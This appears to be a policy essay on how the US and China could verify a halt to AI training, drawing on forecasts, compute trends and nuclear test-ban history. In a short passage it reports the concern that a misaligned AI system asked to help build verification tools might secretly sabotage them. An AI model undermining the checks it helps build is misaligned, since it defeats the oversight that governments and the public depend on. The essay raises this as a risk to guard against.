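How much a halt needs verification depends partly on what leaders think they could gain by cheating. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). A leader who believes this will suspect the other side of running a secret project and will be tempted to run one too. A leader who thinks superintelligence would escape anyone's control has no reason to cheat, but would still want to know about a rival's project to stop it.

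Some people think the United States could act alone. mtslive's newsletter post *America First* claims that no other country can produce a frontier model, and points out that the case for coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the US. But the US would eventually lose its lead during a pause, and MIRI's researchers estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

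Threats might also sustain a halt. AI Frontiers suggests that if one country refused inspections, the other could slow its AI development with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, or cyberattacks on training runs. But a government would have to find a project before it could sabotage it, and its rival might retaliate. Verification therefore seems necessary for a halt that lasts years, but two frightened governments might manage a few months without it.

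### How much they have to build first

AI Frontiers puts the halt before the engineering, the reverse of the usual order. Under its Whole-Lab Inspection proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would be stationed inside each other's AI companies. By its account, this could support many years of delay on its own, and the two countries could use that time to develop better tools.

A recent experiment shows some of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they studied internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, though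 estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the tests.

The answer was that uncertain even though Anthropic cooperated. The public also has to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival government would want to see that evidence.

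This is a problem for a pace limit, which requires someone to measure the speed of research. Checking whether a large training run took place is easier, and inspectors with the company's full logs would have much more information than METR did. A full shutdown needs no new tools, so the claim that checks take years to build applies mainly to a halt that leaves the machines running and has to satisfy a suspicious rival for a long time.

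The legal groundwork is also thin. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article from October 2026, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, several agencies share supervision of AI, and none specializes in AI safety. They put the annual budget of CAISI, the main US testing body, at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

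### A January 2027 start against the forecasts

Nobody knows when political will might arrive. Trump has declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same report quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants a pause and thinks it can't wait until 2027.

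Forecasts of the danger differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that by itself would do better research than the best human team could do without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

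METR's findings were the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts again. They had already done so once that year, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), when Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Forecasts that change this much within a year could change again, in either direction, and the group warns that it published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

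Others in the same circles are less certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi, the blogger who collected reactions to Plan A, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very many people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats such statements as outliers and reports that most people even in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks in a few years.

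The long forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives at all. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected it in 2047. The experts answered before METR's study, and they were predicting a different milestone from the superhuman researcher.

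The table compares these forecasts with the timeline of a verification program that starts in January 2027, based on the lead times from earlier sections. The timeline assumes that both governments cooperate and admit inspectors, which they have not agreed to do.

| Date | Checks available | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Registry of declared chips; inspectors at the largest sites | Superhuman AI researcher has probably arrived, on the short forecast |
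| End of 2028 | Recomputation, if it takes two years or less | Zvi would be surprised to see nothing close to one |
| January 2029 to January 2030 | Devices that report the location of existing chips | |
| Late 2030 at the earliest | Inference-only chips in place of old ones | |
| January 2032 | Recomputation and new secure chips, on the slowest estimates | |
| 2039 | | Experts' 25% date for general AI |
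| 2047 to 2050 | | Median dates for superforecasters and experts |

If the short forecast is right, most of the engineering would not be finished in time even if it started immediately. The useful preparation for 2027 would be inspectors, lists of sites and a rehearsed shutdown. Work on new chips would still help, but only if governments had already stopped AI training by other means.

On the long forecast, a five-year program could begin in 2034 and still finish before the experts' 25% date. Starting early therefore matters most if the danger comes between those extremes, in roughly 2029 to 2035, when each extra year of work could make another tool available. Zvi advises distrusting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, or that fails if the crucial events come later.

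However, an accident could create political will well before AI reached either milestone. Governments would then have a long time before the danger arrived, and they could use it for engineering if the will lasted.

### What more money and AI engineers could speed up

The estimates by Scher and Thiergart already assume very strong political will, which covers most of what money and emergency powers could add.

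AI labor is different because their report dates from 2024. AI systems can already write software, look for design flaws and simulate attacks, and governments could run thousands of copies at once. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI could soon do this work better than the best human engineers.

An advanced processor typically spends about three months in the factory, and packaging and testing add more time. If attackers find a flaw in the first version, engineers have to send a corrected design through the factory again.

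Suppose a device takes three years to develop and install: 14 months for design and testing, five months for each of two passes through the factory, and 12 months for mass production and fitting. If AI made design and testing four times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to 25.5. If they were instant, it would still be 22.

Money can help shorten the last 12 months of the program. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government paid companies to make vaccine doses before the trials had ended, accepting that it might have to throw them away. A government could do the same with verification devices. If 2.5 million enclosures cost $2,000 each, the batch would cost $5 billion, about what the owners of the world's AI chips would lose in five days of a shutdown. Governments could order two competing designs and scrap the worse one. If this halved the time for production and fitting, the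 three-year program would take about 19 months.

A device made from parts already on sale could skip the factory passes and take less than ten months, although someone would still have to show that the parts contain no backdoors.

The other country's engineers also have to be convinced, and neither government could simply trust the other's AI. Cheaters would have AI engineers too. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study whose most capable attackers are state operations equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They suggest that with AI at the level of human experts, a top-priority operation might be equivalent to about 100,000 experts. Some of the hardware installed before then would probably fail, and replacing it would be slow.

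Scher and Thiergart also say that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its makers didn't intend, might sabotage the checks it was helping to build. Sabotage would be hardest to rule out with the most capable models, which would also save the most time.

A surge could plausibly cut a three-year program in half. That would be enough if political will came two years before the danger, but not if it came six months before.

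### Why waiting makes the checks harder

According to a 2024 estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, and progress may have sped up since. METR didn't measure training efficiency directly, but its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Better methods and data presumably explain much of it.

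If algorithms now improve about 1.6 times as fast as before, the yearly gain rises from threefold to roughly sixfold, because 3^1.6 is about 5.8. At twice the old pace, it would be ninefold. Lorica notes that METR's figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, which would imply a four- to fivefold gain.

The table shows what happens to a training run that needs 100,000 chips today.

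| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 6-fold | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 |
| 9-fold | 11,000 | 1,200 | 140 |

The power demand would fall faster than the number of chips, because the computation chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. A run that draws 130 megawatts today would need about 1.2 megawatts in three years, even with threefold gains. Thousands of data centers are about that size or larger, so inspectors would have far more places to check.

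Distributed training, which spreads one run across distant sites, would make the search even harder. Google has already trained versions of its Gemini model across several data centers, though it used its own very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer before exchanging corrections with the others. If an evader used 30% more chips to make up for slow connections and divided them among 20 sites, each site would need 30 eight-chip servers after three years of threefold gains. With sixfold gains, each would need four, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

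These numbers are for matching a model that exists today. In 2030, a cheater with 3,700 chips could make a model as good as one from 2027, which the public might by then have used for years. If that model was harmless, the cheater's would be too. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that developers with the most compute will tend to stay ahead, because they also benefit from better algorithms.

So the harm done by waiting depends on whether the halt begins before or after someone trains a dangerous model. If it begins before, a cheater has to train a model beyond the frontier at that time, which will still take a great many chips. The number of chips needed falls only from then on, and more slowly if the halt also restricts research. If the halt begins after, every fall in the table makes the verifiers' job harder, and they may also have to monitor inference, because anyone with a copy of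 the model could run it.

A registry of large data centers cannot contain a dangerous model once it has leaked, so Scher and Thiergart list strong security for model weights among the things governments must start early. Protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for it, and maybe the weights.

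### The same accident in two worlds

Imagine that in January 2028 an AI agent breaks into the control systems of electricity companies in several countries, and thousands of people die in the blackouts. Within two weeks, the American and Chinese leaders agree by phone to stop all AI training.

If nobody has prepared, both leaders can still order their own companies to shut down, but neither government would have trained inspectors or a full list of the other's sites. It would take about eight months to confirm that the largest declared sites were off, and until then each side would depend on satellite images and spies.

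In the other scenario, the two governments spent 2027 on cheap preparation. They have registries, several hundred inspectors on the payroll, a procedure they have rehearsed in each other's data centers, and prototype taps that engineers from both countries have attacked. In about three months, inspectors could confirm that the largest sites were off.

The five-month difference could decide whether the halt lasts. If public alarm faded after six months, the prepared governments would already have inspection reports to show skeptics at home, while the unprepared ones would have to defend an expensive shutdown without good evidence that the other side was complying.

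The shutdown would also last longer in the unprepared world. Suppose recomputation takes three years to develop, near the middle of Scher and Thiergart's range, and the data centers can't reopen without it. The prepared world would have it in January 2030 and the unprepared world a year later. At $1 billion a day in lost chip value, the extra year would cost $365 billion. Even with a 1% chance of such an accident, a year's head start would be worth over $3 billion, more than 200 times CAISI's annual budget.

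Realistically, neither government would keep nearly all of its AI switched off for two years, let alone three. In the prepared world, they could seek a compromise earlier, for example by reopening sites with slow connections between groups of chips. In the unprepared world, leaders might see a total shutdown as the only credible option and so choose to do nothing.

### How nuclear powers learned to check test bans

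Amodo cites nuclear testing as a precedent for AI verification and names two programs, Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment. The history supports early research, but it also shows that governments can leave a workable verification method unused for a long time.

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, without a treaty or an agreed system of inspection. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An unverified halt between rivals can therefore begin and last longer than a few months. However, each government had a good chance of detecting a large nuclear test from abroad, and an AI training run makes no comparable signal.

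The Pentagon's research agency started Project Vela in 1959, after American tests suggested that underground explosions were harder to detect than scientists had thought. The project paid for seismology, instruments on the ground, and satellites that could detect nuclear explosions in space. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first Vela satellites were launched a week after the treaty took effect.

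The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. The Soviet Union had offered to allow three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. Better seismology would have reduced the need for inspections, so the limits of verification did narrow what the treaty covered, but they did not prevent a treaty.

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until December 1990. From 1976 both governments said they were respecting the limit, but the United States had not ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

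The dispute was partly technical. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the seismic waves that reach distant stations, and the hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves' energy than the older, colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The Nevada formula would therefore overestimate the size of Soviet tests. By the mid-1980s, many seismologists thought they could correct for this. In 1986, American scientists working with a private environmental group installed seismometers near the Kazakh test site, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

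The Reagan administration wanted a more direct method, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. The two governments opened talks in November 1987. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

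The experiment took place ten months after talks opened, and the treaty was in force about three years after they opened. The 13-year delay before the talks was mostly political. The experiment could happen so quickly because the instruments, and the people who understood them, already existed when the talks opened.

The monitoring network for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 stations and detected North Korea's nuclear tests. But 30 years after the treaty opened for signature, it is still not in force because several countries, including the US and China, have not ratified it. Scher and Thiergart hope that strong verification could help bring about AI agreements. The test-ban record suggests that verification can remove an objection, but that a government with other reasons to refuse will keep refusing.

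An AI version of the 1988 experiment would not need a treaty. War on the Rocks explains that the US–China AI dialogue has no verification mechanisms. The dialogue resembles the measures Cold War rivals used to reduce misunderstandings, and a joint test on an openly published model would be a small step beyond it.

### Objections to building the tools early

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also shows the danger in the readiness argument. For years, officials who wanted to keep testing could say that the treaty was not yet verifiable, and they could raise the standard for verification. AI Frontiers reports the same claim about an AI slowdown from opponents and some supporters, who conclude that the United States has no choice but to race.

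People who ask for more research can strengthen that excuse without meaning to. A government might fund verification for five years, point to the program whenever anyone proposed a halt, and then decide that the remaining gaps justified another five years. One protection would be to state in advance which restrictions need no new tools, such as a full shutdown or a ban that a country enforces on its own companies. Another would be to set the test for each tool before engineers start building it, so that nobody could raise the standard later.

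The tools could also stay in use after they are no longer needed. A device that lets a chip run only approved programs could enforce a halt, but a later government could use it to block a political opponent's software. Clark's summary of the MIRI proposals includes tracking important researchers, monitoring their computers and counting consumer chip sales. Authorities would be unlikely to give up such powers easily.

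Gathering chips into fewer places would also concentrate power. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers. This would make those universities depend on the companies that own the data centers. The Institute for Progress recommends preparing, but in its guest post on Noahpinion it rules out any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

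Most of these dangers come from installing the tools, since a prototype on one rack doesn't monitor anyone. A legislature could fund research now and require a separate vote before anyone fitted devices to privately owned chips. Engineers could also favor single-purpose devices. A tap that only records fingerprints of traffic is harder to turn against users than a processor that accepts new rules from whoever holds the signing key. But single-purpose devices adapt less well to new training methods, so a government that expected a long halt would be tempted to choose the flexible kind.

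Delay also harms privacy. Inspectors can leave almost everyone alone if a dangerous run takes 100,000 chips, but if it takes 460, they have to look into small companies and universities. Scher and Thiergart warn that if evaders could pool gaming computers for training, as people have already done to mine cryptocurrency, monitoring might have to extend to machines in people's homes.
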